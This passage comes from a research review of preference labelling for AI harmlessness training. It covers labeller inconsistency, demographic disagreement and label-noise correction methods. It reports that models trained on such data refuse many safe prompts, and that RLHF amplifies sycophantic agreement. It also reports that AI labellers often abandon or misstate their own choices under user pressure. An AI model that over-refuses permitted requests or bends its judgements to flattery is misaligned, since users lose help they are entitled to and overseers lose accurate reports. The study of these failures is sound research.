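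Another objection is that developers can already handle inconsistent labels by extending the Bradley-Terry formula with a parameter for each labeller's reliability or each pair's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is possible, but argue that different kinds of answer need different remedies. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, try to elicit constructed preferences more carefully, and fix tasks that confused people. They also argue that ordinary noise models work badly when errors lean towards leniency.

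The point about leniency is weaker because it relies on the disputed inconsistency score. A model with a setting for each person's strictness could also correct for lenient raters. A bigger difficulty is that these models need data developers seldom collect. Only one worker judged each pair in Anthropic's conversations, and nobody asked that worker the same question again. A single answer can't show whether the worker held a firm judgement or chose at random.

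Repeating some questions would help show whether labellers hold stable judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each labeller 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would cost $250. A labeller who reverses many of their own choices probably has no firm view or isn't reading carefully. Repeating questions won't identify a labeller who consistently applies an unusual definition of "harmful".

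### Defending a choice they never made

People also often fail to notice when someone else has changed their answer, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In an experiment published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped some of the chosen photographs. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

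Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's test set and picked the better response. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of these ten pages, the response shown was the one the person had rejected. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out.

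In one case, a participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed them the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. They praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

But most of the justifications weren't like this one:

| What the justification referred to | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
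| Details from the response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of the cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they didn't object to the swap. Some may have noticed and said nothing. Nine participants who hadn't pointed out any swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 9% figure measures how often people objected, so it may understate how often they suspected a swap.

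Wu thinks the results challenge the assumption that labellers have stable preferences. That goes further than the experiment can show, because the participants made their choices before the swap. A person can choose for good reasons and forget which response they picked a moment later, especially if the two were similar or equally poor. Participants were also asked to pick the better response, so the experiment doesn't measure how firmly people hold judgements about harm.

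The participants matched Anthropic's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.12 on balanced choices. Wu compares this with the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some labels in the test set record which response was less harmful, whereas the participants chose the better one.

If a software fault reversed some labels, a developer who showed labellers their recorded choices and asked for reasons would probably miss most of the errors, because people will often defend whatever they think they chose. Asking labellers to confirm an earlier choice has the same weakness. It would be better to hide the first answer and have them judge the pair again.

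### Length and tone

A labeller without a settled view may fall back on features that are easy to see, such as which response is longer. Wu provides indirect evidence that a reward model trained on Anthropic's data gave slightly higher scores to longer responses (a correlation of 0.16). This could mean that labellers favoured length, but the longer responses may also have been better.

The reward model's preference for length may even come from something other than the labels. Wu also trained reward models after reversing a random half of the labels, so that the labels no longer showed what people preferred. These models' scores followed length more closely than with the original labels, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Labellers can't have caused that, so a reward model giving long responses higher scores is poor evidence that people prefer them.

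None of this evidence is specific to harm, because the data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Length could count against a response when labellers are asked about harm. A proper test would randomly assign labellers to compare either a short or a long version of the same safety advice with the same refusal.

Tone needs the same kind of test. In the Lucifer example, the response the participant had chosen hedged its explanation, while the mistaken one stated everything as fact. The confident tone may have helped the mistake seem accurate, but a single case isn't enough to establish that. Researchers could write hesitant and confident versions of the festival advice and test whether people judge one to be less harmful.

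### Telling an AI labeller that it chose the other response

Developers might use AI labellers to try to avoid these problems. Wu tested fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of responses each. After a model picked a response and explained why, Wu congratulated it as if it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. These rates aren't comparable with the results for people, because the models could still see both responses and their own first answer, while the participants saw only the swapped response.

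Some models seem to have relied on their written reasons to catch the error. When the first answer contained only a letter, acceptance of the error rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. The largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost always caught the error either way, so not all AI labellers have this weakness.

Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly, then claimed that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received the correct version of this test, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. A labeller that switches this often is mostly reporting the last opinion it was given, although reconsidering is sometimes sensible when two responses are close.

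Models were also more likely to accept a false statement about their choice when their original preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it conflicted with the human label, and a model can disagree with an unreliable label for good reason. Asking the model the same question several times would more directly measure how firm its preference was.

In the basic version of Constitutional AI, the model gives one judgement and receives neither kind of follow-up message. The risk is greater when a developer has an AI labeller discuss its judgement with a person or another model. A question that hints at the expected answer could have a similar effect, although this experiment didn't test that.

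## Disagreement about what counts as harmful

Suppose three labellers, Maya, Tom and Ruth, judge the festival pair. Maya skims the safety advice, misses the word "not", and thinks the assistant is recommending mixing the drug with alcohol, so she picks the refusal as less harmful. Tom reads both responses carefully and also picks the refusal, because he takes "harmful" to mean offensive and finds it distasteful for an assistant to chat about illegal drugs. Ruth picks the safety advice. She accepts that it might make a few people more willing to take the drug, but thinks adults should make that decision themselves and need the facts to do it.

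Only Maya has made a mistake about the responses, and she would change her answer if she read the sentence again. Rereading wouldn't change Tom's answer, but he might change it if the developer told him that "harmful" meant likely to cause injury. Ruth could reread everything, accept that definition, and still give autonomy more weight than risk.

Maya's and Tom's labels look identical in the data. Tom's reading is understandable, since Anthropic asked workers, in one sentence of its basic instructions, to get the AI to say both offensive things and harmful things.

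### When one word measures two things

If whole groups differ in how they understand a question, researchers who design psychological tests call the problem measurement non-invariance. Suppose a developer wants labels to measure danger. The question is invariant if people who see the same danger in a response are equally likely to give it a particular label, whichever group they belong to:

P(label | perceived danger, group) = P(label | perceived danger)

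This fails if one group takes "harmful" to mean dangerous and another takes it to mean offensive. If the groups instead share a definition but disagree about how dangerous the festival advice is, their labels would differ even though the question is invariant. The developer would then have learned about a real difference in their views.

Checks on consistency can easily miss the problem. Imagine 100 pairs of responses. In 80 of them, the more dangerous response is also the more offensive one. In the other 20 the two come apart, as when one response politely explains how to make a poison and the other refuses with an insult. Half the labellers judge danger, half judge offensiveness, and nobody ever slips:

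| Check | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The same person judges each pair twice | 100% |
| Two people from the same group | 100% |
| One person from each group | 80% |
| Either group against a "golden" set of clear cases | 100% |

The golden set doesn't reveal the problem because researchers tend to fill such sets with clear cases, which here come from the 80 pairs where both meanings give the same answer. The only sign of the problem is the 80% agreement rate. Nobody has made a mistake, but the disagreement looks like ordinary carelessness. A researcher who assumed independent errors would calculate that each person was wrong about 11% of the time. The people judging offensiveness actually choose the more dangerous response as less harmful in all 20 pairs where the two meanings give different answers.

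Asking people to explain their labels can reveal that they mean different things by harm. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 people rate AI-generated images for harm and invited them to comment. Although the instructions didn't mention image quality, some people treated a distorted face as disturbing, or as a sign that the person was in pain. Another person dismissed such a face as harmless. Some people's harm ratings therefore partly measured how badly the software had drawn a face.

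That shows individuals using the word differently, which isn't quite non-invariance between groups. The study's most striking group difference concerned an image whose prompt involved a racial slur for Black people. Every non-Black rater called the image unsafe, and every Black rater called it safe. The ratings alone don't show whether the two groups understood "harmful" differently or shared a definition and disagreed about the image.

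### Who supplied Anthropic's labels

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic left the meaning of "harmful" to their red team because they considered the concept complex and subjective, so it matters who was on the team. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. About 50 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

Only 115 of the 324 people filled in a demographic survey. Of these, 94 were White, 10 were Black, 3 were Asian and 1 was Hispanic. Nobody was under 25, and only two were 65 or older. About 64% had a college degree, roughly twice the share the researchers give for the US population.

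The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't test whether any of these traits affected the attacks or tell how many of the 50 most active workers were among the 115. The makeup of those 50 matters more than the overall mix, because each supplied about 1.6% of the attacks on average. If ten of them understood "harmful" as Tom does, his reading would have shaped about 16% of the conversations, and a survey of the other 274 workers wouldn't show it.

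### How far judgements differ between groups

Anthropic's conversations have only one label per pair, which is too few to show how people's opinions differ. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that Google researchers built to study these differences, with 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 US raters, aiming for equal numbers across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and had every rater judge every conversation.

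The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". After removing 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, the researchers had 104 verdicts on each conversation. Just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

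Google's safety experts also labelled the conversations, and the raters' majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of them. For 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened for only 4%. The experts also write Google's guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying a stricter policy. Majority voting probably contributed too, since a conversation that 45% of people call unsafe won't get an "unsafe" majority.

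*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) combined these verdicts with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when they return. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

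The researchers picked that conversation as an illustration, and the gap isn't typical. Across all the conversations, race or ethnicity alone had no clear effect after they controlled for gender, age and education, except among seven people they grouped as "Other". The effect of gender alone was uncertain. Combinations of the two mattered more. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, so if White men called 10% of conversations unsafe, East Asian women would call about 5% unsafe. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem.

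These combinations matter for some groups but add little overall. Demographic traits and the round of data collection explained 28.1% of the variation in verdicts when the researchers treated each trait separately, and 29.7% when they also allowed for combinations. Both figures include differences between the three rounds, which had different mixes of people. The first two rounds covered the same 990 conversations, and the third covered 350 new ones.

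Aroyo and colleagues may have hidden some disagreement when they removed unreliable raters. They treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign, then checked each flagged rater's answers by hand. Even so, a rater with sincere but unusual views could still look careless. The researchers acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

Later studies also find differences between groups. In the PluriHarms dataset, Li and colleagues found that people who used social media more, or had experienced more online toxicity, gave prompts higher harm ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which covers AI-generated images, reports a significant difference between ethnic groups (p < 0.01). It also reports smaller differences when people rated harm to others than harm to themselves.

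Wang and colleagues asked about both kinds of harm and give the averages, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Black and White raters differ by 0.39 points when they rate harm to themselves and by 0.19 when they rate harm to others. The question "How harmful is this?" leaves out who might be harmed, so a change in wording could halve the measured difference. Even the question about others is vague. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters had different people in mind, or guessed differently about how sensitive those people would be.

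The difference between men's and women's ratings hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. The difference between White and non-White raters also hardly changed when they removed images depicting race or nationality. This suggests that the differences don't arise mainly because people react more strongly to images of their own group.

The people a text targets sometimes label it less strictly than others do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members and non-members of targeted groups. Non-members gave higher ratings than members to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but more often missed harm in content about Asian people. A developer whose labellers mostly come from outside these groups therefore can't correct the labels by making them all stricter or all more lenient.

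### Strictness cancels out in a comparison, but reactions to content don't

Almost all of this evidence comes from ratings of single items, while most harmlessness labels compare two responses. General strictness doesn't affect a comparison, so a group that rates everything as more harmful would still pick the same responses as everyone else. Two groups would pick differently only if they reacted differently to something in one response that was not in the other, as Black and White raters may have done with the lynching conversation.

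In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) provide the best evidence on which kind of difference is more common. They analysed four datasets of online comments that people had rated for hate speech, toxicity or offensiveness. They tested the effects of up to 19 rater traits and attitudes, more than 300 text features (such as the number of slurs), and combinations of the two. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they kept only effects whose 90% credible interval excluded zero.

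Of the 22 effects that survived in the two datasets analysed whole, 16 were features of the text, six were combinations, and none was a rater trait by itself. For example, older raters responded more strongly than younger ones to hateful words. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings and older liberals gave higher ones, so an average for all older people would have hidden both patterns. Combinations of a trait and a text feature, such as age and hateful words, can change which of two responses a person picks.

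Traits may still have an effect by themselves, because the test was demanding and an earlier analysis of one of these datasets did find effects of traits. Maurer and colleagues think their result may differ because they allowed each rater a personal baseline. Raters in that dataset judged about 50 comments each, so an analysis without baselines would treat 50 harsh ratings from one strict older woman as 50 separate pieces of evidence about older women.

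They also split the raters of another dataset into two random halves with a similar mix of traits. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. A developer who recruits two balanced panels may therefore get somewhat different labels from each. The only personal characteristic that survived in both halves was how much importance people placed on protecting the vulnerable, which is closer to Ruth's kind of disagreement than age or gender is.

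In the remaining dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether a rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These explain less than they seem to, because someone who wants a comment removed has more or less already judged it toxic.

### Asking for a view or giving a rule

A developer has to decide what to do about Tom and Ruth. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguished two ways of writing instructions for subjective tasks like this. Under descriptive instructions, labellers give their own views, while under prescriptive instructions they all apply one specified belief.

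A descriptive version of the festival question would be "In your view, which response is less harmful?" Tom and Ruth can both answer it correctly, and their disagreement is part of the result. A prescriptive version might tell labellers to pick the response less likely to lead to physical injury, and to ignore tone, legality and personal freedom. If Tom and Ruth answered as before, they would now be making a mistake, because the developer has decided that the values behind their answers don't count for this task.

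Anthropic gave labelers descriptive instructions but collected only one answer per pair and trained on it as though it were correct, which makes more sense with a prescriptive rule. The company had no record of how labelers' opinions differed and no standard for finding errors.

A short rule often doesn't settle whether a response is harmful. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, counts unlawful drug use as a non-violent crime. It allows responses to contain information about such crimes but not to enable or encourage them, so the festival advice probably passes. The AEGIS safety taxonomy covers content that encourages or assists people in using controlled substances, and tips on taking a drug more safely arguably assist its use. Two labellers who read either definition carefully could still disagree about what "enable" or "assist" means.

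### Three hundred lines about harassment

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, propose much longer definitions, which they call "constitutions" after Anthropic's method, but each one defines a single category of harm. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and includes a flowchart, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. Separate labels cover what the user was trying to do and what harmful material appeared in the conversation.

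They argue that people can't hold a document like this in working memory, so they fall back on intuition, and that AI models should produce the labels instead. To compare the two, they gave the same constitutions to human annotators and to three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1). Each group of three judged whether the user had harmful intent in 392 test conversations. The table shows how often at least one of the three disagreed with the others:

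| Category | Three people | Three AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Only the difference for non-violent crime is large. For harassment, despite the 300 lines, it comes to about two conversations.

Much of the large difference may come from one line of the definition. The non-violent crime constitution covers piracy, but three of the four human annotators didn't flag a request to download a film for free, and Berlin and Swanda mention 100 similar cases. If the annotator who did flag them was one of the three in the comparison, those cases would make up most of the roughly 118 on which people disagreed. Berlin and Swanda think the annotators relied on a feeling that piracy isn't really a crime. If so, it seems more likely that they rejected the rule or didn't look it up than that they couldn't keep it in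 memory.

Berlin and Swanda base their claim about memory on general psychology research and didn't test it directly. A test would give some people a long definition, others a short one, and perhaps a third group a checklist. All their human annotators had the long definition, so the experiment can't show whether detail made people more or less consistent. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the models' ability to hold the whole document from how consistently the models apply it. They also found that annotators often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of judging the category in front of them, which a better-designed form might prevent.

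Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells products for securing AI systems and has a commercial interest in automated labelling. They haven't released the constitutions, because these contain detailed harmful examples, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison with the same documents.

The results for AI models are stronger because the researchers did vary the length of the definition. On real ChatGPT conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about harassing intent 22.9 times per 1,000 with a one-paragraph definition and 0.4 times with the constitution, which is the paper's headline 57-fold reduction. One of the smallest improvements was for hateful content, where disagreement between Opus and Gemini fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

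Part of the improvement may come from flagging fewer conversations. The harassment constitution allows a flag only when all the required elements are unambiguously present, and harassment was already rare in this data. Flagging less can raise agreement on its own, because models that never flagged harassment would agree on every conversation.

### Agreement on the wrong rule

The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. When Berlin and Swanda tried it on the test conversations, it missed 26 cases, including 17 requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians and six requests involving unnamed targets, such as one about bullying a child. All four human annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 cases as harassment. After several revisions, the constitution still missed 48% of harassment cases, down from 65%.

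Berlin and Swanda mainly look for gaps in a rule by finding conversations on which AI models disagree, which works when the rule is ambiguous. But if a rule clearly excludes something it shouldn't, models that follow it faithfully will all make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the rule look sound. Here, people's shared intuition was better evidence of a gap. Even one person's dissent can reveal a gap. Only one of the four annotators flagged a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated, but the researchers concluded that their hate speech rule did have a gap.

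Kraus and Kroll (2025), two other Cisco researchers, are warier of detailed rules. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recommends clear instructions and practice rounds to reduce careless errors, but advises against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who classified violence on television and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic home-video accidents, in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept as a measure of violence.

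Wang and colleagues go further, arguing for more flexible guidelines that let labellers explain what worries them. Across 5,372 comments, labellers raised concerns that the official categories left out, including fear, which they mentioned 233 times, sometimes about images they didn't consider harmful. The researchers also noticed that labellers tended to leave out other concerns when an image contained nudity, so a person might mark an image as sexual without mentioning the stereotype in it. They suggest asking labellers for a primary and a secondary concern.

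The comments don't represent all the labellers equally, since a third of the labellers left none and 14% left more than 20 each. The researchers also didn't compare flexible guidelines with strict ones, so they can't say how much agreement a developer would lose or whether the labels would be better. They present comments as an addition to policy-based labels.

Another advantage of a written rule over flexible guidelines is that people can read it and object. When Anthropic left "harmful" undefined, a few dozen prolific crowdworkers made most of the decisions about whether offensiveness counted and how much autonomy mattered, and nobody recorded their reasons.

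A developer could have one group of labelers apply the written rule to the festival pair, and ask another group which response they thought was less harmful and why. If the second group mostly made Tom's objection, the developer could clarify the question. If they mostly made Ruth's, clarifying it wouldn't help, and the developer would have to decide whether the rule should give more weight to autonomy.

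## What label errors do to a model trained on them

With enough labels, a reward model can mostly recover from random errors like Maya's misreading of the festival advice, but it will learn a bias that many labellers share, such as favouring refusals whenever a conversation mentions drugs.

### Random flips

Suppose a share p of labellers would prefer response A if nobody slipped, and each label then flips with probability e. A label favours A if the labeller prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does:

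observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If 90% of annotators truly prefer A to B and one label in five is flipped, 74% of the labels favour A. The gap between their Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

Flips shrink large gaps the most. If 20% of labels flip, no response can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so the gap between two responses can't appear larger than 1.39, however dangerous one of them is. This can change which response wins when a developer adds separate scores for harmlessness and helpfulness. Suppose a refusal beats a dangerous answer by 2.20 on harmlessness and loses by 1.50 on helpfulness, so it wins by 0.70 overall. If flips shrink its harmlessness lead to 1.05 and the helpfulness labels are clean, the dangerous answer wins by 0.45.

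More often, label errors increase the amount of data that training needs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, calculate that a method which corrects for flipped labels needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels as ordinary training on clean data, where e is the flip rate. That is about 3 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, about 4 times at 24.5% and about 15 times at 37%. The last two rates are among the possible error rates for Anthropic's crowdworkers.

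Training can work even with a lot of random label noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test in which random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that more labels would have made the trend clearer. The noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula, under which close calls are reversed more often than clear ones, so this was an easier test than flipping a third of the labels regardless of how close the call was.

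### A bonus for refusals

Now suppose that nobody slips, but labellers give every refusal a bonus, b, when they judge how harmless it is:

P(refusal preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(true gap + b)))

If the festival refusal is slightly more harmful than the safety advice, with a true gap of −0.5, it should win 38% of comparisons. With a bonus of 1.2 for the refusal, labellers act on a gap of 0.7 and the refusal wins 67%.

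The bonus moved 29 of every 100 labels from the advice to the refusal. Flipping 29% of the labels at random would have left the advice ahead with 55% of them, so the damage depends on the direction of the errors as well as their number.

Collecting more labels with the same bias narrows the margin of error around the reward model's estimate but doesn't correct the estimate. With 100 labels, a developer would estimate the gap at about 0.7, give or take 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the margin falls to 0.04, but the estimate stays at about 0.7 when the true gap is −0.5.

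The bonus also doesn't worsen the reward model's fit to the labels, because the model can add 1.2 to the score of every refusal and predict the choices perfectly. Random flips can worsen the fit, because they can make the gaps between scores inconsistent. For example, if A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, A should lead C by 4.40. With 20% flips, the first two recorded gaps are 1.05 each, but the recorded gap between A and C is 1.34 instead of 2.10.

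A refusal bonus of 1.2 reverses a pair only when one response is a refusal and the other is better by less than 1.2, as in the festival pair. When both responses are refusals, the bonus cancels out.

The same problem arises when only some labels lean one way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider labellers whose judgement shifts under sustained stress, for example after reading a lot of distressing material. If a fifth of labels come from people under such stress, and the stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of response, the overall preference for that kind rises by 3 points. This creates a score gap of 0.12 between two responses that would otherwise be preferred equally often. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper presents the effect of stress as a hypothesis to test.

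### How training enlarges the bonus

A small error in the scores can have a large effect on the finished assistant. In the reinforcement learning step, developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In an idealised version of this step, the odds of one response against another change as follows, where λ is the strength of the penalty:

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / λ)

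Suppose the assistant starts by refusing the festival question 10% of the time and giving the safety advice 90% of the time:

| | Refusal rate with true scores | Refusal rate with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| Strong penalty (λ = 0.5) | 4% | 31% |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.1) | less than 0.1% | 99% |

Labellers preferred the refusal two-thirds of the time, but with a weak penalty the assistant gives it almost every time.

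Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse this process in *How RlHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for assistants that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that light training increases agreement if, on average, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher than correcting ones. With heavier training, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can be enough to increase it. They also show that training has almost no such effect when the starting model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects, because there is little variation to select from. In their experiments, differences in reward between the two kinds of response were common, and the assistants' behaviour shifted in every configuration.

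The same mathematics applies to refusals, although the paper doesn't test them. It fits what happened with Anthropic's evasive assistants, whose responses to red-team prompts scored near the top of the reward model's range. Kern and colleagues also trained models on tweet labels collected with different screen layouts, and their results show that differences in how people label can carry over into a model's predictions.

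### Refusals after training on Anthropic's data

Chehbouni and colleagues, whose audit found that few of the responses labelled less harmful were acceptable, also trained models on the data. They used three older models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because these had no extensive safety training that could explain the results. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the labels to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

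The researchers tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and of safe prompts that a model might wrongly refuse:

| Model and training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, helpfulness data only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, full data | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia, helpfulness data only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia, full data | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT, helpfulness data only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
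| OPT, full data | 26.0% | 62.5% |

All three models learned from the harmlessness data to refuse unsafe prompts more often than safe ones, but GPT-2 also refused a third of the safe prompts.

Some of these refusals may have been expressions of confusion, because the researchers counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. They noticed more responses in which the model apologised for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. A model that imitates the preferred responses would be expected to apologise often, since nearly half of those responses were unhelpful.

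The models also seem to have learned to treat mentions of some groups of people as dangerous. Chehbouni and colleagues took XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination and substituted 50 identity terms into each. GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Words such as "young" are more common in the helpfulness data, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness data, where people were trying to provoke the model.

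To test this explanation, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms and retrained the models. GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2%, and OPT's from 26.0% to 21.4%, while Pythia's rose slightly. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell in all three models, so part of the change may come from having less harmlessness data. For almost every identity term, though, GPT-2 also refused fewer of the safe prompts containing that term.

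Even correct labels gave the models many poor responses to imitate, so these results don't measure the effect of wrong labels. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to train on the same pairs with corrected labels. Still, the experiment suggests that excessive refusal can come from poor data. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work and found that half treated the loss of helpfulness as a trade-off for safety.

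### Training on cleaned labels

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) test the effect of label errors more closely. To make HH-Clean, they used the votes of their eight reward models to reverse or drop about 39% of the harmlessness labels. They left the other pairs unchanged, including those where people might reasonably disagree.

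They then used DPO to train one copy of Llama-3-8B on the original data and another on HH-Clean, and had both answer 100 prompts from Anthropic's test set. GPT-4o compared the answers. The model trained on HH-Clean won or tied 77% of the time, the best result among the cleaning methods they tried. With three other training methods, the figure was between 71% and 73%.

The 77% includes ties, so two equally good models would get the same result if 54% of the comparisons were ties. With only 100 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points. The prompts came from a test set that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, so the result doesn't show how much safer the cleaned data made the model.

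A bigger problem is that AI models both cleaned the labels and judged the result. High-scoring reward models often learn from datasets such as UltraFeedback, which consists of ratings by GPT-4. If the reward models and GPT-4o both rate detailed answers highly, cleaning will produce a model that GPT-4o judges better, even if the original labels were right. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may not match people's true preferences. They also report that a model trained on HH-Clean predicted 83% of the labels in its test set, compared with 72% for the original data, but removing disputed pairs makes the remaining labels easier to predict.

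Cleaning labels by a vote of reward models can repair both random and directional errors, provided the reward models don't share them. If the labelers and the reward models both overrate refusals, the vote will match the mistaken labels and leave them uncorrected.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Developers can also keep every label and change how the model learns from it. Chowdhury and colleagues do this with a version of DPO that assumes a fixed share of labels, e, has flipped at random. Ordinary DPO gives the model a penalty, L, that is larger when the model disagrees with the label. The corrected method also calculates the penalty for the opposite label:

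corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × L(label as recorded) − e × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the model gives the truly better response an 82% chance of being preferred. The ordinary penalty is 0.2 if the label is right and 1.7 if it has flipped. If one label in five is flipped (e = 0.2), the corrected penalties are −0.3 and 2.2. The average is then 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.2, the same penalty the model would have received with clean labels. The method cancels the effects of flipped labels on average without identifying which labels flipped.

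The correction works well when its assumption is true. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with another model's sentiment score as the true reward. After they randomly flipped 40% of the preferences on average, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 at the end of training, while the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the correction raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

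The gains on Anthropic's data were smaller. Nobody knew the true error rate, so the researchers tried values from 10% to 40% and found that 10% worked best. With Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4 again as the judge, ordinary DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 45.8%, and the corrected method by 51.2%. The researchers chose the 10% value by its accuracy on test labels, which presumably contain the same kinds of error, so the result doesn't mean that 10% of the labels are wrong.

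The correction can't remove a bonus for refusals, and can increase it. In effect, it reverses the flip formula by subtracting e from the recorded preference and dividing by 1 − 2e. This turns 74% back into 90%, but in the refusal example it turns 67% into 78%, so the refusal's undeserved lead grows from 0.70 to 1.27.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) uses Anthropic's data to show that the pattern of label errors matters. It compares random label flips with flips that favour shorter responses, a bias that would also help bare refusals. Once the length-based flips reached 20%, Dr.DPO, a method that explicitly models noise, did worse than ordinary DPO.

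Newer methods don't assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, based on the length of the responses and how strongly the model prefers one of them. This could help if long responses tire labellers. But if most labels wrongly favour refusals, the model will learn to favour them too, and the method will treat the correct labels as likely errors.

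*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes that no method can undo flipped labels on close calls. In a simulation, the method it reports reversed between 27% and 85% of the flipped labels, and did better the more clear-cut the flips were. At least 98% of the labels it reversed really had been flipped.

### Weighting labels by estimated rationality

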